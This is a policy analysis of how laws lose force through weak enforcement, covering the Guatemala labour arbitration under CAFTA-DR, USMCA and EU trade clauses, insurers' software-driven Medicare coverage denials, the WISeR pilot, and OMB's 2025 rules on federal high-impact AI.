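The Dominican Republic–Central America Free Trade Agreement (CAFTA-DR) links the United States with five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. Its labour chapter contains a weak non-regression clause. Under Article 16.2.2, each country "shall strive to ensure" that it does not depart from its labour laws in a way that weakens internationally recognised rights. The clause requires only effort, and other countries cannot take a breach of it to arbitration.

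Countries can go to arbitration over Article 16.2.1(a), under which a party "shall not fail to effectively enforce its labor laws". The article requires a government to enforce whatever labour law it has, but does not stop it from changing that law. A government that disliked its labour code would therefore run less legal risk by openly weakening the code than by ignoring it. Paiement also points out that a country that breaks its labour duties faces only a fine, while a breach of the commercial chapters can bring trade sanctions.

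Unlike the US appliance statute, Article 16.2.1(a) covers proxy change directly, because it makes non-enforcement itself a breach. The case is good evidence of how hard it is to prove non-enforcement. It is much weaker evidence that protection had fallen, because the arbitrators did not have to ask whether Guatemala had once enforced its law better.

### The four elements

The Office of the US Trade Representative's *Oral Statement by the United States* (2015), delivered at the hearing, lists four things a complaining country has to prove. The two governments disagreed about all four, and the CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel's *Final Report of the Panel* (2017) settled what each one means.

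1. The rules at issue are labour laws. The treaty defines these as laws on certain labour rights that the executive branch can enforce. Guatemala argued that the failures of its courts therefore did not count. The arbitrators held that a failure by any branch of government counts.
2. The government failed to enforce them effectively. The United States came close to saying that any violation left uncorrected was a failure. The arbitrators thought no country could meet that standard. In their view, enforcement is effective if employers generally obey the law and can reasonably expect their competitors to obey it too.
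3. The failure happened "through a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction". This means a connected line of behaviour, though it need not be a deliberate policy. Thirty missed inspections in a year could be isolated lapses if the inspectorate deals properly with 20,000 complaints.
4. The failure occurred "in a manner affecting trade between the Parties". Guatemala wanted proof that prices or trade flows had changed. The United States thought it enough that a trading company had saved labour costs. The arbitrators took a middle position: the failure must give some competitive advantage to an employer engaged in trade between the countries.

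A government can defend itself under Article 16.2.1(b) by showing that it used its discretion reasonably, or that it moved resources in good faith to more urgent labour matters. The arbitrators placed the burden of proof on the government using this defence, since governments rarely know how others set their priorities. The EU–UK treaty has a similar clause on discretion, so the ruling could be useful there too.

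### Nine years from complaint to ruling

In April 2008 the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, and six Guatemalan unions complained to the US Department of Labor. They presented five case studies and reported that violence against trade unionists had risen since the trade deal. According to *Wrong Turn for Workers' Rights* (Gottwald, Vogt and Compa, 2018), in January 2009 the department found "significant and systemic gaps" in Guatemala's enforcement but declined to argue that the failure to investigate attacks on unionists breached the treaty.

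The department gave Guatemala six months to improve. Guatemala sent inspectors to three factories and resolved one dispute to the worker's satisfaction. At another factory, some dismissed workers got their jobs back and then faced new retaliation. The US government nearly closed the case, but the unions kept it open by sending evidence of dozens more violations.

The United States asked for arbitration in August 2011, but the two governments then negotiated an enforcement plan, which they signed in April 2013. Guatemala did not carry out important parts of it, and the United States revived the case in September 2014. The arbitrators held a hearing in June 2015, and the one Guatemala chose resigned that November. The ruling came out in June 2017, nine years after the unions complained.

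### The unenforced court orders

Guatemala's labour code gives judges very little choice. Once workers file a list of demands for collective bargaining, their employer needs court permission to dismiss anyone. If the employer fires workers without it, the judge must order their reinstatement within 24 hours of receiving their complaint and name a court employee to carry out the order. The judge must also fine the employer, raise the fine if the employer still refuses to reinstate them, and eventually refer the case for prosecution.

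USTR alleged that employers had dismissed at least 89 workers for forming unions and at least 111 for trying to settle disputes through conciliation, and that the authorities had taken no effective action in most of these cases. Guatemala replied that some workers had not turned up to be reinstated or had withdrawn their claims, that others had settled with their employers, and that higher courts had overturned some of the orders.

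The CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel found that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders for 74 workers at eight worksites. Only one of these failures, at the garment maker Avandia, met the treaty's condition that a failure affect trade between the parties.

| Employer | Business | Period of the failure | Finding on trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avandia | Garments | November 2006 to August 2007 | Gained a competitive advantage |
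| Fribo | Garments | April to August 2009 | No evidence of how the delay affected union organising |
| Alianza | Garments | March 2010 to July 2014 | Only one unlawful dismissal proved |
| Solesa | Rubber | November 2010 to May 2014 | No adequate evidence that it exported to the treaty countries |
| ITM | Port labour | February 2008 to March 2014 | No evidence that exporters gained |
| NEPORSA | Port labour | June 2008 to May 2014 | No evidence that exporters gained |
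| RTM | Port labour | August 2010 to May 2014 | No evidence that exporters gained |
| ODIVESA | Port labour | May 2011 to August 2012 | No evidence that exporters gained |

In November 2006, Avandia fired all nine members of a new union's provisional committee, just after they tried to start collective bargaining. A court ordered their reinstatement eight days later, but after nine months seven still did not have their jobs back and the other two had returned to worse ones. Nobody testified about the effect on the remaining staff, but the arbitrators inferred that firing all the leaders and getting away with it must have removed the risk of a union for some time, which gave Avandia an advantage.

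The arbitrators did not draw the same inference about Fribo, where 15 workers were back within about three months and no evidence showed that any of them led the union. The four port companies load and unload ships but do not export anything themselves, so the United States also had to show that they passed their savings on to exporters. It offered no evidence about the companies' fees or about how much port labour adds to an exporter's costs.

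The arbitrators never decided whether the eight failures formed a "course". The failures were alike, the law was strict, and statistics from a slightly later period showed employers disobeying court orders at a high rate, all of which pointed towards a course. But some of the arbitrators thought 74 workers at eight worksites over about five years was a small number. The arbitrators assumed for the sake of argument that a course existed, because the United States was going to lose on the trade question anyway.

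A breach required both conditions to hold for the same failures. The eight failures together might have been a course of inaction, but nothing showed that they affected trade as a group. They could have affected trade if they had been so well known that other employers began to break the law without fear, but the United States had no evidence of this. Avandia's case affected trade, but a single case was not a course of inaction.

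### The failed inspections

The United States also accused Guatemala's labour inspectors of not doing their jobs. Some had allegedly asked workers to pay the inspectors' travel costs, or had spoken only to employees the employer picked. The long delay hurt this part of the American case, because the arbitrators could find a breach only from events before the request for arbitration in August 2011, and most of the examples were later. For instance, a coffee farm admitted in March 2014 that it did not pay the minimum wage, but this could not establish a breach.

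The United States proved only one of the earlier examples, in which managers at Fribo obstructed inspectors in September 2007 and the labour ministry did nothing about it. A single failure was not a course of inaction, so the arbitrators rejected this claim without having to consider whether the failure had affected trade.

Reports by UN bodies and the International Labour Organization described much wider problems. The United States cited them only to rebut Guatemala's assurances and built its claim on particular workplaces, so the arbitrators did not rule on the inspectorate as a whole. If the United States had argued from the start that the whole system was failing, it might have found it easier to prove a course of action or inaction, but it would still have had to connect that course to trade.

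### The unions' criticism and the panel's defence

The unions were furious at the arbitrators' decision. Celeste Drake of the AFL-CIO concludes in *After nine years, arbitrators bounce AFL-CIO complaint on Guatemala labor conditions* (People's World) that such labour provisions "simply do not work". Paiement objects mainly to the trade condition, which he expects to make future cases very difficult. An illegally fired worker suffers the same harm whether or not the employer exports.

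Critics also object to the procedure. Brooks (2022), in *Enforcement of labor standards in trade agreements*, identifies four schools of opinion on the case and finds that all four think it was wrong to exclude the unions that had complained from the formal arbitration. The unions' absence may have affected the result, since the arbitrators said more than once that they lacked evidence from organisers about what the dismissals had done to the unions.

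The CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel's decision is reasonably defensible. The treaty uses the words "affecting trade", which would have little effect if every violation at an exporting company qualified. The negotiators had an obvious alternative in the broader term "trade-related", which an earlier North American labour agreement used. The panel also rejected most of what Guatemala asked for. It did not require proof of intent, changed prices or an exact saving, and it accepted that keeping a union out can be a commercial advantage.

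The ruling's bigger weakness is the evidence it demanded. The arbitrators wanted at least a rough idea of how much the employers had saved compared with their total labour costs. The employers held those figures, and the arbitrators had no power to make anyone hand them over or to call witnesses. Their doubt about the number 74 is also hard to assess without knowing how many reinstatement orders Guatemalan courts issued in those years. Seventy-four failures among thousands of orders might be bad luck, but the same number among a hundred would mean the system had broken down.

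### Repairs in later trade agreements

In May 2007, before the ruling, Congress and the Bush administration agreed to strengthen the labour rules in new trade deals. The deals should forbid countries to lower labour standards, punish labour breaches in the same way as commercial ones, and give governments less room to defend weak enforcement as a matter of discretion. CAFTA-DR was already in force and kept its old text.

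The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in July 2020, made the trade condition easier to meet. A failure to enforce counts as affecting trade if it involves a company or industry whose goods or services cross the border, or compete with those that do. An arbitration panel must also presume that the failure affected trade unless the accused government proves otherwise. Under these rules, the failures at all three garment makers would probably have met the condition, because customs records showed that the companies exported to the United States. The complaining country must still prove that the failure to enforce was sustained or recurring, and an isolated case does not qualify.

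The rapid response mechanism, a separate procedure, also avoids that requirement. It lets the United States or Canada act against a single Mexican workplace that denies its workers the right to organise or bargain collectively. Once Mexico agrees to review a complaint, it has 45 days to do so, during which the complaining government can delay the final settlement of customs accounts for goods from that workplace. If a panel confirms the violation, the complaining government can withdraw the workplace's tariff benefits and block the goods of repeat offenders. This puts pressure on the employer, who can end the violation, as well as on the Mexican government.

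The United States first used the mechanism in May 2021, at a General Motors plant in Silao. The plant's established union had interfered with a vote on its own contract. Workers rejected the contract in a new vote that August, elected an independent union in February 2022, and had a pay rise of 8.5 per cent by May. This took a year, while the Guatemala case took nine. By early 2025 the United States had used the mechanism more than 30 times, and most cases ended in an agreed plan without going to a panel.

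The first panel ruled against the United States in April 2024, deciding that it had no jurisdiction over the San Martín mine, where a strike had begun in 2007, long before the agreement existed. The mechanism also excludes minimum wages and workplace safety, and Mexico can use it against an American employer only where the US labour board has already obtained an enforceable order. The mechanism's future is uncertain because any of the three governments could decline to extend the agreement at its first joint review, set for July 2026.

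### The EU's duties under its own agreements

Rich countries usually write these clauses with poorer trading partners in mind, but the clauses bind both sides. *When Internal Politics Meet External Duties* argues that the EU is now breaking the clauses in its own agreements. Every EU trade agreement of the newer type since the 2011 deal with South Korea has a chapter on labour and the environment. These chapters generally require each side to enforce its laws in these areas and not to weaken them for the sake of trade. Many also require each side to keep improving those laws, or try to.

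The article's examples are mostly environmental. The EU has twice postponed its ban on goods linked to deforestation. A package of simplifications that the European Commission proposed in February 2025 cut the number of companies that must report on sustainability by about 90 per cent. It also exempted about 90 per cent of importers from the EU's carbon charge on imports, though the Commission estimates the charge still covers 99 per cent of the emissions. Whether that exemption is a large regression depends on whether one counts importers or emissions, a problem that Australia's renewable target also raised.

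The argument is strongest for agreements such as those with Georgia and Singapore, which state that the parties "shall continue to improve" their laws. This duty has no trade condition, and postponing a stricter law does not improve anything. But the agreements do not specify how often a party must improve its laws, and the EU could point to other laws it has tightened.

Many recent EU agreements forbid a party to weaken its laws "in order to encourage trade or investment". Intent is normally difficult to prove, but the Commission has repeatedly justified its changes as a way to make European business more competitive, so a complainant could quote the Commission itself. It is harder to establish whether a law that does not yet apply provides any protection that could be weakened. The EU–UK treaty partly resolves this by counting targets set for later years, but the clauses quoted in the article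 do not.

The weakest claim is that the EU has failed to enforce its laws, as is partly conceded in the article. Parliaments and ministers normally decide when a law takes effect, and officials cannot enforce it before then. The rollbacks also openly change the text of the laws, so they are not evasion, even if they breach a treaty.

A complaint might not achieve much anyway, because under most of these agreements a panel of experts can only make recommendations. The governments most concerned with the deforestation law may also not want to complain. Brazil, a party to the draft agreement between the EU and the South American bloc Mercosur, asked for the delay because it feared for its exports.

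### Why US courts rarely review non-enforcement

The United States could take Guatemala to arbitration for not enforcing its laws, but people in the United States can seldom take their own government to court for the same thing. In the main precedent, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for lethal injections, a use it had never approved. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court ruled that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law.

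Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that an agency must weigh its budget, its priorities and its chances of success, and that judges are badly placed to do this weighing. He also reasoned that an agency that does nothing uses no force against anyone. Congress can overcome the presumption by writing enforcement guidelines into the statute. The Court left open what should happen if an agency adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its legal duties.

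*United States v. Texas* (2023) added an obstacle to challenging weak enforcement in court. Texas and Louisiana sued over guidelines that told immigration officers to focus on arresting people who threatened national security, public safety or the border. The states argued that Congress had said officers "shall" arrest certain other people. A lower court found that the policy cost the states money, but the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that they had no standing to sue. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on an old principle that nobody has a legal interest in whether the government prosecutes someone else.

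Louisiana did much better in the dishwasher case, where it challenged a repeal. Officials who want less regulation therefore have a reason to stop enforcing a rule instead of repealing it.

Courts have good reasons for restraint, since ordering more arrests or inspections in one area would take staff from another. Kavanaugh also noted that a suit might succeed if Congress had expressly authorised it, or if an agency had stopped enforcing a law altogether. Judges can more readily order a specific act that a statute requires, such as an inspection by a fixed date, than a general improvement in enforcement. Without such provisions, a law that relies on one public enforcer can go unenforced with little notice. The same risk applies to New York City's little-enforced law on hiring software.

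Federal pollution cases show how far enforcement can fall while the statutes stay the same. The Environmental Integrity Project, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, counted the civil lawsuits that the Justice Department filed on referrals from the Environmental Protection Agency. It found 16 in the first 12 months of the second Trump administration, 76 per cent fewer than in President Biden's first year. The count leaves out cases the agency settled out of court, and it does not measure pollution. A new administration also inherits many of its cases, so the effect of skipping inspections now may not appear in the figures for several years.

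## Medicare: coverage decisions made by contractors with predictive software

Private insurers run much of Medicare, the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over. Southern Cross owed its residents no human rights duties because the law did not clearly cover private contractors, but federal rules explicitly apply to these insurers. The rules set out what insurers must cover and who must review a refusal. The dispute is over whether software now makes many of the refusals in practice.

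Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service, usually after the patient has had it. In Medicare Advantage, the alternative, the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each person who enrols, so the insurer gains when it spends less on care. By 2023 more than half of those eligible had joined such a plan, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). Nearly all of these plans require prior authorization for some services, meaning the insurer must agree to pay before the patient gets the care. Few patients who are refused can afford to pay for the care themselves. In 2023 traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and therapy after patients leave the hospital.

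### A floor on coverage and on judgment

One federal rule requires Medicare Advantage insurers to cover everything that traditional Medicare's hospital and medical insurance covers, except hospice care. Another requires a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise to review any denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it (42 C.F.R. § 422.566(d)). Insurers may therefore let software approve requests by itself, but not deny them on medical grounds.

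Each rule would be weak without the other. Some criteria for care after a hospital stay are vague, such as whether an illness is "complex enough" to need further hospital treatment, so the right to coverage depends on a competent person reviewing the patient's records. That review would be little help if the insurer could apply a stricter test than Medicare's. Together the rules require a minimum of human authority over one kind of decision, and they predate the current argument about AI.

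The floor is an ordinary minimum. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, can rewrite the review rule through the normal procedure, and the coverage insurers must provide rises or falls with traditional Medicare's. CMS has recently tightened the rules, and since January 2024 an insurer may use its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. In a February 2024 memo, CMS added that insurers may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care, but must base the decision on that patient's circumstances. CMS did not explain how an insurer should keep the prediction from influencing the person who decides.

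### The Senate investigation

In May 2023 the Senate subcommittee began requesting records from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages and published their findings in October 2024. They obtained denial rates for care after a hospital stay, which insurers did not have to report to anyone.

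| Requests denied (per cent) | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing: UnitedHealthcare | 1.4 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 12.6 |
| Skilled nursing: Humana | 7.1 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Skilled nursing: CVS | 18.8 | 19.0 | 18.0 | 19.7 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation: UnitedHealthcare | 43.6 | 41.8 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation: Humana | 55.4 | 42.3 | 49.5 | 51.3 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation: CVS | 39.3 | 37.9 | 45.9 | 48.1 |

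UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for these requests changed the most. With long-term hospitals included, it rose from 8.7 per cent in 2019 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, or from roughly 22,000 denials to 75,000. Yet its denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 per cent. CMS collected only this overall rate, so its figures barely showed the change.

The increase coincided with new software. In May 2020 a sister company of UnitedHealthcare bought naviHealth, a contractor that manages care after hospital stays. naviHealth's program nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients. In one 2019 case it projected 16.6 days in a nursing facility, and according to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth ended coverage on day 17. UnitedHealthcare began moving its Medicare Advantage patients to naviHealth in 2021. In 2022, the first full year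 of the arrangement, UnitedHealthcare denied nursing facility requests at nine times the 2019 rate.

The timing is suggestive, but the same records give reasons for doubt. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities had already tripled in 2020, before naviHealth took over. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, yet its denial rate for nursing facilities was lower in 2022 than in 2019. Across all three kinds of facility, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate in 2022 was 22.7 per cent, still slightly below its rivals' rates, which were about 25 per cent for Humana and 26 per cent for CVS based on the facility figures. UnitedHealthcare may have been catching up with them.

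Better evidence that software raised denials comes from a different UnitedHealthcare program. In early 2021 the company tested a model that approved some requests automatically and left the rest for staff. Minutes of an internal committee record that staff worked faster and denied more requests. The committee heard that the model had found evidence for denial that the original reviewers had missed, and it tentatively approved the model a month later. If that explanation is right, the extra denials were correct. Even so, the minutes suggest that software that can only approve requests can still affect denials, because it selects which cases go to a reviewer and influences what the reviewer notices.

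CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many cases that the company thought it should deny. CVS reviewers could see the software's recommendations in the file, although CVS told the subcommittee that it did not direct reviewers to read them.

Contractors can increase denials without predictive software. Humana's denial rate for long-term hospitals rose from 39.9 per cent in 2020 to 61.4 per cent in 2022. In late 2021 a senior medical director gave reviewers presentations that stressed the high cost of these hospitals and offered strategies for explaining denials. The subcommittee's staff could not establish how far Humana used predictive technology, but they considered the three companies' figures troubling whether software or human discretion had produced them.

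### The inspector general's findings

A high denial rate does not breach the coverage floor if the patients did not qualify. In 2022 the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reviewed a sample of requests that insurers had denied in 2019 and found that 13 per cent met Medicare's coverage rules, equivalent to about 85,000 wrongful denials that year. This is direct evidence that insurers fell below the floor, but it does not show that software was the reason.

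The inspector general returned to the subject in June 2026, using June 2024 data from 19 insurers. These insurers cover about 86 per cent of Medicare Advantage enrolment, according to PALTmed (2026), a professional association for post-acute and long-term care. They denied 12 per cent of requests for nursing facilities, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. Patients or their doctors appealed 18 per cent of those denials, and the insurers overturned 95 per cent of the denials appealed. Out of every 100 denials, therefore, insurers overturned about 17 and upheld about one on appeal, while nobody appealed the other 82.

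naviHealth handled half of all the requests. It denied 14 per cent, compared with 11 per cent where insurers reviewed requests themselves and 9 per cent for other contractors, and insurers later reversed 97 per cent of its appealed denials. For the more expensive facilities naviHealth denied far more, 73 per cent of requests for long-term hospitals and 68 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. The inspector general questioned whether insurers train and supervise their contractors properly.

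Reversals on appeal overstate the error rate if patients mostly appeal the strongest cases. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, adds another reason for caution. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. An insurer might therefore give way even when it thinks it was right. But it would still save money on every patient who doesn't appeal, so this explanation hardly justifies the first decision. Even when the insurer later reversed an initial denial, the denial had delayed care by five or six days on average.

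### The insurers' reply and the Cigna case

All three insurers told the Senate subcommittee that their software can only approve requests and that people make every final denial on medical grounds. naviHealth similarly told Ross and Herman, whose reporting for the health news site STAT made nH Predict widely known in 2023, that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. It called the tool "a guide" that helps doctors and families see what care a patient may need. An internal UnitedHealthcare presentation from 2022 described staff running nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. The company told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the program decided who entered a facility.

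If this is true, the insurers have obeyed the text of the review rule, which specifies who must review a denial but not how long the review must take or how free the reviewer must be to disagree. Ross and Herman reported that UnitedHealthcare set performance goals that required staff to keep close to the algorithm's predictions. A reviewer in that position might give only nominal human review, meaning that they approve a denial without the time, information or power to decide otherwise.

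Time is the easiest of these to measure. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, had signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna's system, PxDx, compared each treatment's code with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay, and queued mismatches for a doctor to sign. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

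Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, that it was used for common, low-cost procedures, and that nobody went without care because patients had already been treated. A patient could still be left with the bill, and while these are fair points about the harm, they do not explain what the doctor's signature added.

In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California. The case concerns private health plans, so the Medicare rule did not apply. The patients relied instead on plan terms under which a medical director decides whether treatment is necessary. In 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others proceed, finding that the patients had plausibly alleged a breach of those terms. A judge assumes at that stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the reviews took a second. It also did not set a minimum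 time for a proper review.

If the 1.2-second figure is accurate, reviewers can't have read the medical files, because nobody reads that fast. Longer times are harder to interpret. UnitedHealthcare's committee heard in 2021 that another tool, which pointed reviewers to the main evidence in a file, cut six to ten minutes from each review. Reviewers may have spent less time searching for evidence or less time thinking about it.

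### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Several Medicare Advantage patients and the families of others are suing UnitedHealth Group and naviHealth in Minnesota, alleging that the companies used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care. The proposed class action, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in 2023.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal Medicare law displaced several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims. He let the contract claims continue, and later confirmed that they cover only breaches of the plan's own terms, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), a summary of the court record. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that UnitedHealth's plan materials said clinicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs can sue because the company repeated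 the human-review requirement to its customers. YL had a similar fallback in her agreement with the care home. This protection is fragile, since an insurer with vaguer plan materials might face no such claim.

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs internal records on whether it designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Regulators had never required this evidence. The records could show how reviewers treated predictions they disagreed with, which can't be learned from denial rates.

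UnitedHealth then asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, under which courts refuse damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has accepted. The families objected in their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed the amendment on 1 September 2026 and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). None of these rulings decided whether nH Predict caused a wrongful denial.

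### WISeR: paying companies from the savings

Until 2026 traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization, which made it a useful comparison for the private plans. In January CMS began to change that with a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and similar tools to screen requests for more than a dozen procedures that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. A doctor may treat the patient without prior authorization, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

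The rules on what Medicare covers have not changed, but CMS changed who applies them and how it pays for the work. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) reports that Medicare reimburses its usual claims contractors for the cost of their reviews but pays the WISeR companies a share of the spending they avert. CMS also waived legal provisions that might have restricted who could carry out prior authorization.

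CMS calculates the payment by applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's quality score to a regional benchmark price for the service, according to its *WISeR Payment Methodology*. Suppose this comes to $100 for one refused injection. The company earns nothing if it approves the injection and $100 if it refuses, but it loses the $100 if the patient wins on appeal. A poor quality score costs it only $5 to $10, judging by internal records that EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. On these terms alone, a wrongful denial earns the company money on average unless the patient is certain to get it reversed.

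CMS disputes that the companies have an incentive to deny requests. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS holds that their incentive is to get the decision right the first time, and that it will monitor denials and cut payments if it finds deficiencies. Doctors can also resubmit a refused request as often as they like, which makes an unjustified refusal less likely to last. Paying contractors only for the cost of reviews would give them little reason to look hard for waste. But CMS could have offered a quality bonus for accurate approvals as well as accurate denials, and it chose to base the payment on denials.

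As in Medicare Advantage, a licensed clinician must make every final denial. In the pilot, the clinician works for a company that earns money from denials, and CMS set the requirement in the pilot's documents, which it can revise more easily than a statute.

GAO was also asked whether CMS should have sent the plan to Congress before starting. The health department argued that its notice was exempt because it was only guidance. In May 2026, GAO applied the look-through approach to the government's own label, concluding from the notice's effects on doctors and patients that it was a rule. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) quotes GAO's finding that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies.

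CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies in the program's first months, between January and March. It told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. It questioned the "denial patterns" of Virtix, in Washington. Genzeon accepted full responsibility, and another company, Zyter, blamed technical problems that it said had not affected its clinical reviews. EFF's records show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in three months and that Virtix denied more requests than it approved. In Ohio, by contrast, Innovaccer warned CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready.

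The first independent estimate of the effect on care came in November. Researchers at Brown and the University of Minnesota compared health records from the six pilot states with trends elsewhere from 2024 to mid-2026. *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) reports that patients in the pilot states received 15 per cent fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20 per cent less of the other targeted services. The gap was widest in the first three months, when the backlogs were worst, so delay may account for some of it, and doctors may also have stopped requesting authorization.

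Hannah Neprash, the lead author, said that the study cannot yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Any charge of evasion depends on this, because if the patients did not need the injections, Medicare saved money without reducing its protection. Appeal results would help to settle the question. In June 2026 lawmakers asked CMS for those results, along with approval and denial rates for each state, in a letter published by the Office of Representative DelBene (2026).

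The WISeR pilot's future is uncertain. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would ban funding for it, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. A stopgap spending law that expires on 11 December 2026 has kept it running.

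## US federal AI safeguards: agencies that classify their own systems

A government agency wrote Medicare's rule on human review, which binds private insurers. The rules for federal agencies' own AI systems are looser, because each agency decides which of its systems need safeguards.

The current safeguards date from 3 April 2025, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued a memo numbered M-25-21 and titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. Agencies had 365 days to implement these practices, after which they had to stop using any high-impact system that fell short.

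The memo sets a minimum that OMB can lower by issuing a new memo. The memo itself replaced one that the Biden administration had issued in March 2024. It also creates no rights for the public, so a person would struggle to sue an agency for ignoring it.

### The minimum practices and the exceptions

An agency must test a high-impact system before using it and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment. The agency must then monitor the system for harm, train the staff who operate it and, where appropriate, take feedback from users and the public. It must also provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". People affected by an AI-enabled decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

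The memo's requirements on oversight and appeals set a loose minimum for human authority over AI systems. OMB did not specify how long a review should take, what the reviewer must read, or whether the reviewer must be free to overrule the system.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

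Pilot projects are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Where possible, people must be able to opt in and out of a pilot. The memo does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices.

### The "principal basis" test

AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil liberties, privacy, health, safety, and access to jobs, housing and public services. An agency can therefore keep a system out of the category by arguing that the decision matters little or that the output plays too small a part in it.

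OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include identifying criminal suspects, tracking people's locations, assessing risks in immigration cases, deciding who gets benefits and screening applicants for federal jobs. An official can overcome the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the system does not meet the definition of high-impact. The agency must publish a summary of its reasons, and OMB can ask for the full document, but nobody outside the agency has to agree.

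Under OMB's memo, a system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the label just by pointing to human oversight. But a footnote adds that AI can be part of an important process without being a principal basis for the result. A system can therefore influence a decision about somebody's liberty without having to meet any of the minimum practices, although OMB recognises elsewhere in the memo that AI creates risks even when it "merely informs" a decision.

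*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) finds surprising continuity between the Biden and Trump memos and notes that the 2024 definition already included the phrase "principal basis". Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo while working in the Biden White House. However, the 2024 lists of presumed uses covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes as the old test. The 2025 list covers only AI that serves as a principal basis. Read literally, the 2025 list is circular, because a system must meet the main condition before an agency has to presume that it does. In practice, agencies have treated the list as a starting point and then argued about the condition.

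OMB also changed the text openly. It dropped duties to notify people harmed by AI-enabled decisions and to let people opt out of such decisions, and it removed voting systems and many educational uses from the presumed list.

### The 2025 inventories

Most civilian agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. The 2025 lists contained about 3,600 uses, nearly 70 per cent more than in 2024. Agencies classed 445 of them (12.3 per cent) as high-impact. In 2024, 351 uses (16.5 per cent) needed extra safeguards under the Biden administration's categories. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but determined that they were not.

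Part of the fall in the high-impact share comes from a change in NASA's reporting, so the fall is weaker evidence of mass reclassification than it appears. NASA listed 425 uses, up from 18, mainly because it started to include research projects, and it classed only one as high-impact. Without NASA, the government-wide share would have been about 14 per cent. The number of high-impact uses rose even though their share fell.

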